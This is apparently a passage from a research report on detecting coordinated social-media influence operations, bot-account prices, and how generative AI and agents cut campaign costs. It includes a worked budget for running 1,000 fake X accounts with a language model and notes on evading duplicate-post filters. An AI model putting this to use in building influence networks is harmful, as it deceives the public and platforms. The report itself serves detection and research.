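DiResta observed that much of the apparent confirmation came from people describing how social media felt. A better test would start with accounts that a platform had tied to Russia before 8 October and compare their hourly posts, replies and likes with their activity in earlier weeks. Outsiders could do part of this for posts and replies, but they would need X's help with likes, because since June 2024 X has shown who liked a post only to its author.

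## Finding accounts that act together

A careful operator can make one fake account look like a person, but a campaign needs many accounts to push the same message. Researchers can therefore look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method, and many later studies use a version of it.

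The method needs no labelled examples of bots, and it can find accounts run by people as well as by software. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their five case studies. In two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human, so a tool like Botometer would have missed them.

### From posts to a network

One of the case studies covers tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during Syria's civil war. It involved seven steps:

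1. **Choose a behaviour** that independent people are unlikely to have in common. It could be posting the same links, images or sequences of hashtags, or posting at the same times. Here it was reposting the same tweets.
2. **Drop accounts with too little activity.** The researchers left out accounts with fewer than ten reposts, because two accounts that have each reposted one tweet can easily match by luck.
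3. **Turn each account into a vector,** a list of numbers. Each number records how often the account reposted one particular tweet.
4. **Give rare items more weight.** Two accounts that both repost an obscure tweet have more in common than two that repost a famous one.
5. **Compute the similarity of each pair.** The result runs from 0, if they share nothing, to 1, if they share the same things in the same proportions.
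6. **Keep only the strongest links.** The researchers kept the top 0.5%.
7. **Extract the groups.** Any accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through others, form a group.

The researchers highlighted two of the resulting groups, one that reposted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that reposted messages attacking them. The method doesn't show whether either group was fake.

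Steps 4 and 5 use two formulas. In the first, N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item:

weight of an item = log(N ÷ n)

similarity of A and B = sum of (A's number × B's number) over all items ÷ (length of A's vector × length of B's vector)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

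### An example with three accounts

Suppose accounts A and B each share links 1, 2 and 3, while account C shares links 3 and 4.

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts sharing the link (n) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight, log(3 ÷ n) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.10 |

Without weights, A and B score 3 ÷ (√3 × √3) = 1. A and C share one link, so they score 1 ÷ (√3 × √2), or about 0.41.

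With weights, link 3 counts as zero because every account shared it. A and B still score 1, but A and C now score 0. This makes sense if link 3 is a news site's live page about the war, which thousands of unconnected people might post.

Giving link 3 no weight makes less sense if most of the accounts in the data belong to the campaign. Link 3 could then be the article that the campaign was promoting, and the formula would discard the best evidence. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses log(1 + N ÷ n) instead, which never falls to zero. With that weight, A and C score about 0.21.

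### How similar is too similar?

Keeping the top 0.5% of links will produce some links even if nobody coordinated, because every dataset has a top 0.5%.

Busy accounts overlap more by chance, so a fixed similarity cutoff can't reliably separate coordinated accounts from unrelated ones. Silva and colleagues compared the hashtags used by accounts in data on a Cuban operation and found two pairs that each had a similarity of about 0.74. That was far more than chance would explain for the less active pair, but less than chance would usually produce for the more active pair. Two accounts that had each used hashtags 500 times would typically score above 0.9 even if they were unrelated.

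To work out what chance would produce, the researchers simulated accounts that were just as active as the real ones but picked items at random, with popular items coming up more often. They did this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels and calculated:

p = (1 + number of simulated scores at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of simulations)

If 499 of the 100,000 simulated scores were at least as high as the real one, p would be about 0.005. But about one in a hundred pairs of accounts that act independently will have a p below 0.01 by chance, so 800,000 such pairs would include about 8,000 of them. The researchers therefore ranked accounts by combining the evidence from several behaviours and from all of an account's partners.

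A missile strike makes thousands of people post at once, which can make unrelated accounts look coordinated. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) describes two ways to allow for such coincidences. One redraws the hour of each post from the account's usual daily pattern, so that two people don't look coordinated just because both are awake in the evening. The other redraws the times at which accounts shared an item from the times at which everyone shared it. If most people reposted a video within ten minutes of its release, two accounts that did the same would not stand out.

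### Ten seconds or a day

Many studies link two accounts only if they did the same thing within a set period, and its length affects which groups appear. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested periods from 10 seconds to one day on 14 known influence operations. Short periods picked out tightly synchronised accounts but can miss slower coordination, which long periods caught. However, long periods may also link people who merely reposted the same popular tweet hours apart.

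The researchers also tested overlapping periods. If one account reposts a tweet at 11:59:55 and another at 12:00:05, dividing time into whole minutes separates them, although they acted ten seconds apart. Overlapping the periods made little difference to the results, perhaps because the researchers already combined each period with the next before looking for groups.

A researcher who looks for coordination within only one time window may find only one kind of operation. A scripted repost network may act within seconds, while paid staff who receive their themes in the morning may take all day.

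### The #russia network

In *Unmasking Coordination* (February 2026), Yu and Wu applied this kind of analysis to 685,491 tweets with the hashtag #russia. They linked accounts that posted similar text at similar times, then identified which tended to post first (leaders) and which tended to post after them (followers).

The leaders formed a stable core, averaging about 1,741 accounts, while the followers changed considerably. The followers typically posted about 30 minutes after the leaders, too late for a ten-second window to catch.

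Yu and Wu also sorted the tweets into clusters by content, and found that 67% of the links between leaders and followers ran from one cluster to another. The 30 most prominent leaders posted in about seven clusters each, and some in as many as nine. The messages therefore spread through several topics at once. If this was one operation, removing a single cluster would have left much of it in place.

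The title calls the behaviour inauthentic, but similar text and timing don't establish that. News organisations would also form a stable core of leaders covering many topics, and their readers would repeat their headlines over the next half hour. These figures also don't show how many people outside the network saw the tweets.

An earlier study of copied tweets about the war, by Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe, 2022), reported that exact or close copies made up about 3% of the tweets it collected in February 2022. The share rose to about 7% on 3 March, when #IStandWithRussia was trending. The suspicious clusters that day had different aims, including asking the West to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, criticising India's government for supporting Russia, and promoting a cryptocurrency donation scam.

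### Testing the method on known operations

To measure how accurately a method detects coordinated accounts, researchers need accounts whose status they already know (ground truth). *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed operations in China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela. These accounts had posted 49 million tweets. For comparison, the study also included ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects.

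The table gives average accuracy for five behaviours, first with the strict thresholds of earlier studies and then with thresholds the researchers tuned using the known answers. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Behaviour | Earlier threshold | AUC | Tuned threshold | AUC |
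|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting quickly | Within 10 seconds | 0.53 | Within 60 seconds | 0.62 |
| Reposting the same tweets | Top 0.5% of links | 0.55 | Top 20% | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same web links | Top 0.5% of links | 0.61 | Top 20% | 0.72 |
| Using the same hashtag sequence | At least 5 hashtags | 0.59 | At least 3 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | Similarity of 0.7 | 0.47 | Similarity of 0.95 | 0.52 |

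The method did little better than guessing with the strict thresholds, which earlier researchers had chosen to avoid accusing innocent people. It missed most of the operation. Someone investigating a new campaign couldn't tune the thresholds by checking the results, because they wouldn't yet know which accounts belonged to it.

Luceri and colleagues scored each account by its place in the whole network instead of its single strongest link. An account that moderately resembles 200 others may be more suspicious than one that closely resembles one friend's account. Their measure was eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many well-connected accounts. Compared with filtering links, this raised precision (the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation) by an average of 0.42 and caught about as many of the operation's accounts.

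Linking two accounts if they shared any one of the five behaviours brought the average AUC to 0.83. No single behaviour worked well for every operation. Shared web links connected 94% of the accounts in the Russian operation but only 44% of those in the Cuban one. Shared reposts connected 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones.

The best results came from a classifier trained on the positions of labelled accounts in the combined network. It reached an average AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. On pooled data from all the countries, it had a precision of 0.95 and identified 70% of the operation accounts.

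Like bot detectors, even a classifier this accurate would produce many false positives on a real platform. The data contained about 16 ordinary accounts for every operation account, so the pooled result implies that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly one ordinary account in 450. If one account in 1,000 on a platform belonged to an operation, about three-quarters of the accounts flagged at the same error rates would be innocent.

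### How good is the ground truth?

Twitter's methods for finding the operation accounts remain unclear. If it found them partly because they acted together, a method that looks for coordination will do well on those accounts, but this doesn't show how well it would find the ones Twitter missed.

Another weakness is that the researchers compared the operation accounts' full histories with at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. Based on their totals, the Chinese operation accounts averaged about 2,660 tweets each, compared with 46 for the ordinary users. Accounts that tweet more overlap more by chance, so some of the measured accuracy may come from the difference in volume.

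Silva and colleagues controlled for account activity and got a lower average AUC of 0.75 across nine operations, though the data and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The version that did best overall separated the accounts in one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on the Cuban one, but it scored 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, which is worse than guessing. They could score only about half of the 9,822 operation accounts because the rest had posted too little of the material the method needs. The method would therefore miss a network of quiet accounts or of accounts that only like posts.

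Detection methods also tend to perform worse on new data. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that performance fell on campaigns that weren't in the classifier's training data and on communities of legitimate users. A new war is likely to involve both. AI agents that vary their wording and timing could make detection even harder, as a later section discusses.

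### Which signals work on TikTok

Methods designed for Twitter don't transfer easily to TikTok, where reposts are rare and much of the message is in the video. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) examined 793,000 videos about the US election that 238,000 accounts posted in August and September 2024.

Identical hashtag sequences worked well for finding coordinated accounts. In August they revealed 68 accounts whose usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name. The accounts posted within five minutes of each other, and their videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. Synchronised posting and links to the same websites also exposed groups, including one that sold merchandise to supporters of both parties.

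A group of accounts that appeared in September used the war in Gaza to ask for donations for families there. Most had usernames ending in "family". Their videos opened with unrelated clips, such as trending jokes, which probably kept people watching longer. The accounts also put election keywords in their descriptions, perhaps so that TikTok's recommender would show their videos to people interested in the election. Luceri and colleagues considered the group probably inauthentic because its accounts reused profile pictures and swapped usernames. Some also used the same PayPal links, but most had their own. A volunteer helping several real families could produce some of the same pattern, and the researchers didn't establish where the money went.

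Other signals failed to single out coordinated accounts. Matching videos by what people said in them linked huge numbers of accounts, because TikTok users constantly reuse clips of the same speeches and news reports. Similar comments mostly came from people reacting to the same video. Accounts that replied to or made split-screen responses to the same people were ordinary partisans.

The study gives no accuracy figure because nobody had labelled the accounts in advance. The researchers checked the groups by hand, which can show that a group looks suspicious but not how many the method missed. TikTok appeared to have removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts.

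### Activists, fans and governments

Activists who coordinate openly show up in these networks as well. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on a single day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts posting the same hashtags. Their owners had used an app called Backfire Trump, which posted from their accounts to tell the president about gun deaths. Fans of a commentator can produce the same pattern without an organiser, because they repost many of the same messages soon after they appear.

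*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this is in wartime. The study analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023, and kept only the strongest 0.001% of links. This left 541 accounts in 11 groups of at least six.

Most of the groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One posted a message calling for restraint, copied from a Quaker lobbying organisation's campaign. Another asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza during a communications blackout. A third promoted accounts belonging to the Ahmadiyya Muslim community.

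The Quaker campaign was genuine, but the accounts that copied its message had written almost nothing else and reposted heavily. Elmas and colleagues thought a network of repost bots might have been involved. The accounts could also have belonged to real people, since many people use Twitter mainly to repost things and might have posted the organisation's text because it asked them to.

The researchers also examined the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had reposted. They judged 12 misleading, all from just three groups. Six came from a group that mainly reposted two accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Five came from a group promoting an Indian fact-checking organisation, which had shared old footage from Egypt as evidence that Al Jazeera staged scenes of dead bodies in Gaza.

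These counts also depend on how the study classified posts and defined groups. An AI model sorted the posts first and one of the researchers checked only those it had flagged, so the study may have missed other misleading posts. "Misleading" also included claims still in dispute, such as who caused the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital. A fourth group had copied a claim about the explosion word for word, but the count excludes it because too few of its members had reposted the same tweet.

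Accounts promoted by the coordinated groups generally got little engagement from outside those groups, although a few, such as the commentator Jackson Hinkle, had a wide following of their own.

A pattern of reposts can't establish that a state controls a group of accounts. The group that reposted Khamenei's accounts might have consisted of Iranian officials, paid contractors or sincere admirers, and Elmas and colleagues say it would take more evidence to show that a state was behind it. Payment records, shared devices or internal documents could provide that evidence.

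The same caution applies to claims that governments work together. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported that thirteen states' operations interacted strategically on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared these operations with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Egypt's and the UAE's operations, for instance, had seemed connected to Qatar's, but the ordinary users interacted in much the same way. None of the study's 197 tests found a statistically significant sign of coordination between states. The tests may have missed weak cooperation, since some countries had very few accounts (Qatar had 29), but the original pattern is no longer evidence of cooperation.

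### Less data from X and Meta

Incomplete data badly weaken this kind of research, because it depends on matching one account's activity with another's. If two accounts repost the same tweet, a random 10% sample of all reposts has only a 1% chance (10% × 10%) of including both reposts. A sample large enough to estimate public opinion may therefore be useless for finding a network.

When Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, academics also lost its search archive, the source of the ordinary users in the tests of state-backed operations. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), researchers can now get free data from X only in cases covered by EU law, and must otherwise pay. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application.

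As a result, researchers have become more dependent on old data and on a few large funders. The activity of the operation accounts in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* dates from 2020 or earlier, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the wars in Gaza and Iran. The tweets in the Gaza study came from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The study's dataset included only tweets that mentioned both sides and contained no offensive words, so it may have missed some of the most aggressive campaigns.

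### What EU law offers in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. Both are for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public security.

The first route, Article 40(12), has applied since 2023 and covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Platforms still decide much of what researchers get. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes long applications and contracts, and some platforms that reject projects by reading the law narrowly. Some also ask to see research before publication, which could discourage criticism. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations that found platforms delaying or refusing requests. TikTok approved no applications for data on the war in Ukraine in late 2025, which suggests that this route may yield little.

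The second route covers data that the public can't see. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and a portal for requests opened that October. Researchers have to be independently vetted, disclose their funding and explain how they will protect the data. National regulators oversee the process. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026. It also warns that researchers need funding to get through the application but need the data to win that funding.

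EU privacy law also makes it harder to study platforms, particularly to search for coordination. Researchers may collect only strictly necessary data, but they can't know which accounts acted together until they have compared them with many that didn't. They may also struggle to specify the records they need, because outsiders don't know exactly what a platform keeps.

The law focuses on risks within the EU, so a study of Russian accounts aimed at German voters easily qualifies. Researchers studying what people saw in Kharkiv, Gaza or Tehran would presumably have to show a connection to the EU.

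If regulators interpret the second route broadly, researchers could use it to get evidence that a coordination network can't provide, such as records of which posts a recommender showed to which users before and after a group of fake accounts became active. But the rules don't settle which categories of data the platforms must hand over, so it is unclear whether researchers can obtain such records.

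## What a network costs and what generative AI changes

Detection costs operators money even when it doesn't stop them, because they have to replace the accounts that platforms remove. They pay mainly for accounts, internet connections and devices, writing, and supervision. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or video on request, has made writing very cheap. It has cut the other costs by less, and it doesn't provide an audience.

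### What an account costs

Most platforms text new users a code before letting them open an account. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these companies' prices in December 2025.

In the year to July 2025, verifying one account cost an average of $0.10 on X or Instagram and $0.11 on TikTok. At $0.10 each, verifying 10,000 accounts, the number that a firm described in the next section bought, would cost $1,000. Prices depend on the country of the phone number. The average was $0.08 in Russia and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID.

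Prices averaged $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Other users on these apps can see an account's phone number, so an operator posing as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations probably caused the rise, though prices alone can't show who was buying.

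Many verification attempts fail, which raises the price of a working account. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the unreliable seller and $0.29 from the reliable one.

Buying a ready-made account can cost less than verifying a new one. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found average prices of 1.3 euro cents for an X account and 0.8 cents for an Instagram account across three markets. It is the latest in an annual series from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Prices may be this low because sellers are clearing out accounts that they registered with cheap phone numbers or have already used for spam.

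### How long bought accounts last

Between September and November 2025, the NATO researchers bought fake engagement for 126 harmless posts on seven platforms. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and identified 30,011 accounts that had supplied them. They reported spending €252, or about a quarter of a cent for each comment, like, share or view. They give the same total for a separate test of adverts, which casts some doubt on the figure, but the ten payments they traced came to about $230, so the price seems roughly right.

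After five weeks, they checked how many of the accounts still existed. If a platform removes accounts at a steady pace, the daily rate is:

daily removal rate = 1 − (share of accounts left after 35 days)^(1/35)

On X, 18% of the accounts were left, a loss of 4.8% a day. An operator keeping 1,000 accounts running for 30 days would need about 1,430 replacements, for a total of 2,430 accounts. At 1.3 cents each, they would cost €32. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other platforms.

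| Platform | Price of an account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Cost of keeping 1,000 accounts for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 84% | €10 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | 43% | €32 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 68% | €75 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 56% | €112 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 79% | €122 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | 100% | €195 |
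| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | 70% | €2,600 |

The TikTok engagement figure is uncertain, because the researchers give 68% in their table and 83% in their text.

Platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. But except on VKontakte (VK), replacing them costs so little that removal barely affects a network's budget. Replacing a persona is much more expensive, because an empty account costs a few cents but doesn't come with the persona's followers.

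For some purposes, speed matters more than how long the fake activity lasts. If a burst of posts gets a slogan onto a trending list, deleting the posts three weeks later won't undo the exposure. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, down from 96% the year before, and were fastest on TikTok and Instagram.

The experiment was small and avoided politics, so these removal rates may not apply to accounts that post war propaganda every day. But commercial networks also take on political work. The accounts that delivered the test engagement mostly promoted things like cryptocurrency, but some on VKontakte also spread pro-Kremlin posts, and some on four other platforms promoted content praising China's military.

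Connections and devices are a more visible expense because police can seize some of the equipment. By late 2024, Ukrainian authorities had dismantled more than 80 bot farms with around 10 million fake accounts, according to the study's previous edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024). Ukraine's security service contributed to that edition, and the count is hard to check independently.

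### One campaign with writers and with a model

Suppose an operator wants 1,000 accounts on X to post four comments a day each for 30 days, or 120,000 comments in total. The calculation below uses the removal rate from the NATO experiment and, to be cautious, a price of €0.10 per account, close to the Cambridge figure. The other prices are assumptions:

- **Connections and devices** cost €1 per account for the month.
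- **Writers** earn €40 a shift and produce 200 comments each, the top of the range that Ludmila Savchuk had to meet at the Internet Research Agency.
- **A language model** costs €2 per million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each comment uses 1,000 tokens, most of them instructions.
- **Supervision** takes two people at €80 a day each. One chooses themes and checks the comments, and the other keeps the accounts working.

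| Cost over 30 days | Paid writers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and replacements | €243 | €243 |
| Connections and devices | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Writing | €24,000 | €240 |
| Supervision | €4,800 | €4,800 |
| **Total** | **€30,043** | **€6,283** |
| **Per comment** | **€0.25** | **€0.05** |

The model cuts the total cost by 79%. Writing falls from 80% of the budget to 4%, and supervision becomes the largest expense, at 76%. A cheaper model would therefore save the operator very little unless it also took over some of the supervision.

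The result doesn't depend much on the price of the model. If the model cost ten times as much, the total would be €8,443, still less than a third of the cost with writers. How much each writer produces matters more. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Agency's 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak in 2016. At that rate, writers would cost far more than in the table, but the figure seems to count the output of only one American campaign and the staff of the whole Agency.

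Market prices also suggest that comments have become cheaper. An earlier study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that €10 bought about 200 fake comments in 2022, or about 5 cents each. In the 2025 advertising test, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each. AI could explain the fall, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues don't report how the sellers wrote the comments. Sellers on Instagram also delivered more than three times as many comments as ordered, which lowered the average price. Sellers can charge less than the operator in the table would pay because they use the same accounts and staff for many customers.

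### From invented profiles to rewritten comments

In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm with 968 accounts on X. Staff at RT had developed it, and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, operated it. The operators used AI to help create fictitious account holders, many of them supposedly American. This saved them work on setting up accounts as well as on writing. The announcement gives no figure for how many people saw the posts.

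In 2023, operators in Russia were probably already using software to write praise while paying people to write arguments. Sokolova's *Bots On Russian Social Media* analysed 7.3 million comments that 120,000 fake accounts left on VKontakte that year. Accounts that attacked Ukraine and insulted other users wrote 73% of the comments. They posted more on weekdays than at weekends, which suggests paid staff. A smaller group of accounts posted cheerful comments about life in Russia and didn't follow this weekly pattern. Sokolova thinks a neural network probably wrote those comments. Current models can generate arguments too, so operators may no longer divide the work this way.

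Between January 2024 and April 2025, 3,634 automated Telegram accounts posted 316,790 comments in channels for the occupied areas of Ukraine. Many of the comments were about local services, such as the restoration of the water supply. About a third of the comments were unique. According to DFRLab, which investigated the network with the Ukrainian company OpenMinds, operators often use language models to turn one message into hundreds of versions.

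At the average price in the Cambridge index, verifying 3,634 Telegram accounts would cost about $3,200, or one cent per comment in these channels. The real cost per comment is probably lower, since the accounts also commented elsewhere and a state may have cheaper sources of phone numbers. One account lasted only one day but posted 1,391 comments, many adapted to the conversation, in 65 channels and chats. Removing it afterwards would have cost the operator less than a dollar.

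Telegram removed accounts, but new ones quickly replaced them. After 124 stopped posting on 3 September 2024, another 159 became active on 5 and 6 September.

The network also seems to have saved money on supervision by not checking every comment. Some were nonsense, and a few ended up criticizing Russia. In the budget above, cutting the person who reads the comments before they go out would save €2,400.

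Telegram has no home feed that shows users posts from unfamiliar channels, so these bots reached readers by commenting in channels that local people already read. DFRLab argues that the aim was to make support for the occupation look like the majority view, an effect that doesn't depend on any ranking system.

### What AI companies have seen

AI companies can see what operators ask for, including work that never appears in a post. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of users who probably worked from China. Both asked for short comments in bulk, on subjects from American electricity prices to Israel. One group also asked for code to automate logins and for help writing reports to its managers, one of which recommended keeping backup accounts. AI was reducing the cost of running accounts and supervising staff as well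 as writing posts. Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement.

A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August hardly used ChatGPT for its main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the institute's website. Of 36 articles that the company checked on the site, 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying is even cheaper than using a model, and the real scholarship made the institute look credible. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

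Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The largest by output was a French advertising agency's network of about 70 invented news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, including 318 on the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of which supported the government's position in its conflict with Rwanda. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles, but few real readers appear to have responded.

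Some operators used Claude to manage their operations. A Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic used it to write employment contracts, score staff articles and recommend dismissals. An Istanbul technology company used it to build software for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and prepared files on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan's civil war. During the 2026 Iran war, Iranian state propagandists attributed false claims to American think tanks such as RAND.

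If software can do this work reliably, the example's €4,800 supervision cost would fall too. With one supervisor instead of two, the model-run campaign would cost €3,883.

These cases aren't a random sample. Each company sees only its own users, chooses which cases to publish, and sometimes closes an operation before it has had time to find an audience. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations favours locally run Chinese models, so the operators in its own cases may be the less careful ones.

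### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with invented journalists, part of a Russian campaign that also spread false stories about Ukraine. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mainly from RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The change was easy to date because some articles included stray notes from the model, one of which named Fox News as the source.

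The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. They left the two months just before the change out of their baseline because the site had slowed down then, which would have made the increase look larger. They couldn't rule out other causes, such as new staff or more money, and they don't know what production cost before or after.

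To measure the breadth of the content, they used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, then calculated:

entropy = −sum of (topic's share × log of topic's share)

The average article's score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, on a scale where an article about a single topic scores 0 and one divided equally between two topics scores 0.69. This average mainly shows how much each article mixes topics, although Wack and colleagues conclude from it that the site covered more varied topics. A site that published 28 articles, each about only one subject and all on different subjects, would score 0.

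The change in the site's sources is better evidence that its content became broader. When the operators copied articles, they were limited to sites that already shared their slant. With AI, they could translate a Russian article or add cynicism about NATO to an American one. The site also published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for the extra coverage of Ukraine and of the war that began in Israel and Gaza that October. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, which is normally an editor's job.

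In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive than the earlier ones, and readers didn't find the site less credible. This is a fairly demanding comparison, since people had written the earlier articles for publications with real audiences. But the researchers showed participants the articles, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would have come across them on their own.

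DC Weekly's most successful story, a false report that President Zelenskyy had bought yachts, owed little to this extra output. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. The rewritten news probably made the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to the story.

### Is distribution the bottleneck?

In most of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, generative AI did not bring operators larger audiences, which suggests that a shortage of writing wasn't what had held them back. Anthropic found that material had the widest genuine reach when state media broadcast it over FM radio, satellite, shortwave and global television. Those outlets already had audiences before AI, as did the publications that ran articles by the invented journalists OpenAI describes.

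Operators can pay to show content to people, but getting those people to engage with it is harder. In the 2025 test, the NATO researchers spent €130 on adverts from fake accounts and got 206,234 views, or 63 cents per thousand. That is cheap, though about ten times the price of fake views on X (about 6 cents per thousand), and the adverts presumably reached real people. They received only 200 likes. Similarly, the invented Russian think tank that Meta removed had paid for advertising but had very few followers.

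The opposing view is that posts spread better when their wording can be varied cheaply. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts. With AI, each account can word the claim differently, so readers are less likely to recognize a campaign and filters for duplicate posts are less likely to catch it.

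Variation also helps because hundreds of copies of one TikTok video all fail if the video is dull. Suppose one script in 20 appeals to viewers, and each upload of an appealing script has a 20% chance of catching on, so an average upload catches on 1% of the time. If the operator posts one script 300 times, the campaign can succeed only if that script is appealing, so its chance of success is about 5%. With 300 different scripts, at least one upload catches on about 95% of the time. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could generate hundreds of short videos for €10, so an operator can now afford to post different videos instead of copies.

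This advantage disappears if every script has almost no chance of catching on. If none of the French agency's 8,913 articles caught on, and each had the same independent chance, that chance was probably below one in 3,000. At those odds, 300 scripts would have at most about a 10% chance of producing a success. Videos on TikTok should have better odds than articles on a new website, because TikTok tries out unknown videos on viewers, while a new website has to attract its own readers.

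Cheap AI-written text can also reach readers through comments under popular posts. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found for the NATO study that accounts in older networks mostly reacted to each other, while newer ones use AI to write relevant replies to journalists and influencers. Those replies may still go unread. Cyabra judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 were fake, but the study gives no error rate for that judgement.

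Both views fit the evidence if the value of variation depends on whether the operator posts where there is already an audience. Producing a thousand versions of an article achieves nothing if nobody visits the site. But in a Telegram channel that a town relies on for news about its water supply, varied comments can pass for the opinions of many residents, and the operator pays nothing to attract readers.

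## AI agents that run accounts and coordinate them

Once a language model writes the posts, supervision is a network's largest cost. AI agents could take over much of that work because they can operate software and carry out tasks with many steps. An agent might open an account, find posts to reply to, and try a different approach if nobody responds.

### Three degrees of automation

Operators use AI in three main ways, which differ in who or what decides what each account does next. In the simplest, AI writes the posts and people publish them. In a more automated setup, a central program directs a set of AI personas and controls when each one acts. In the most automated, AI agents plan, post and adapt to one another without anyone assigning each task.

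*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels because it separates agents that change their tactics from agents that also change their intermediate goals. It treats agents that revise their own goals as speculative. It counts a group of agents as a swarm only if they have lasting identities or roles, share information and respond to what happens around them. A thousand accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule would not be a swarm.

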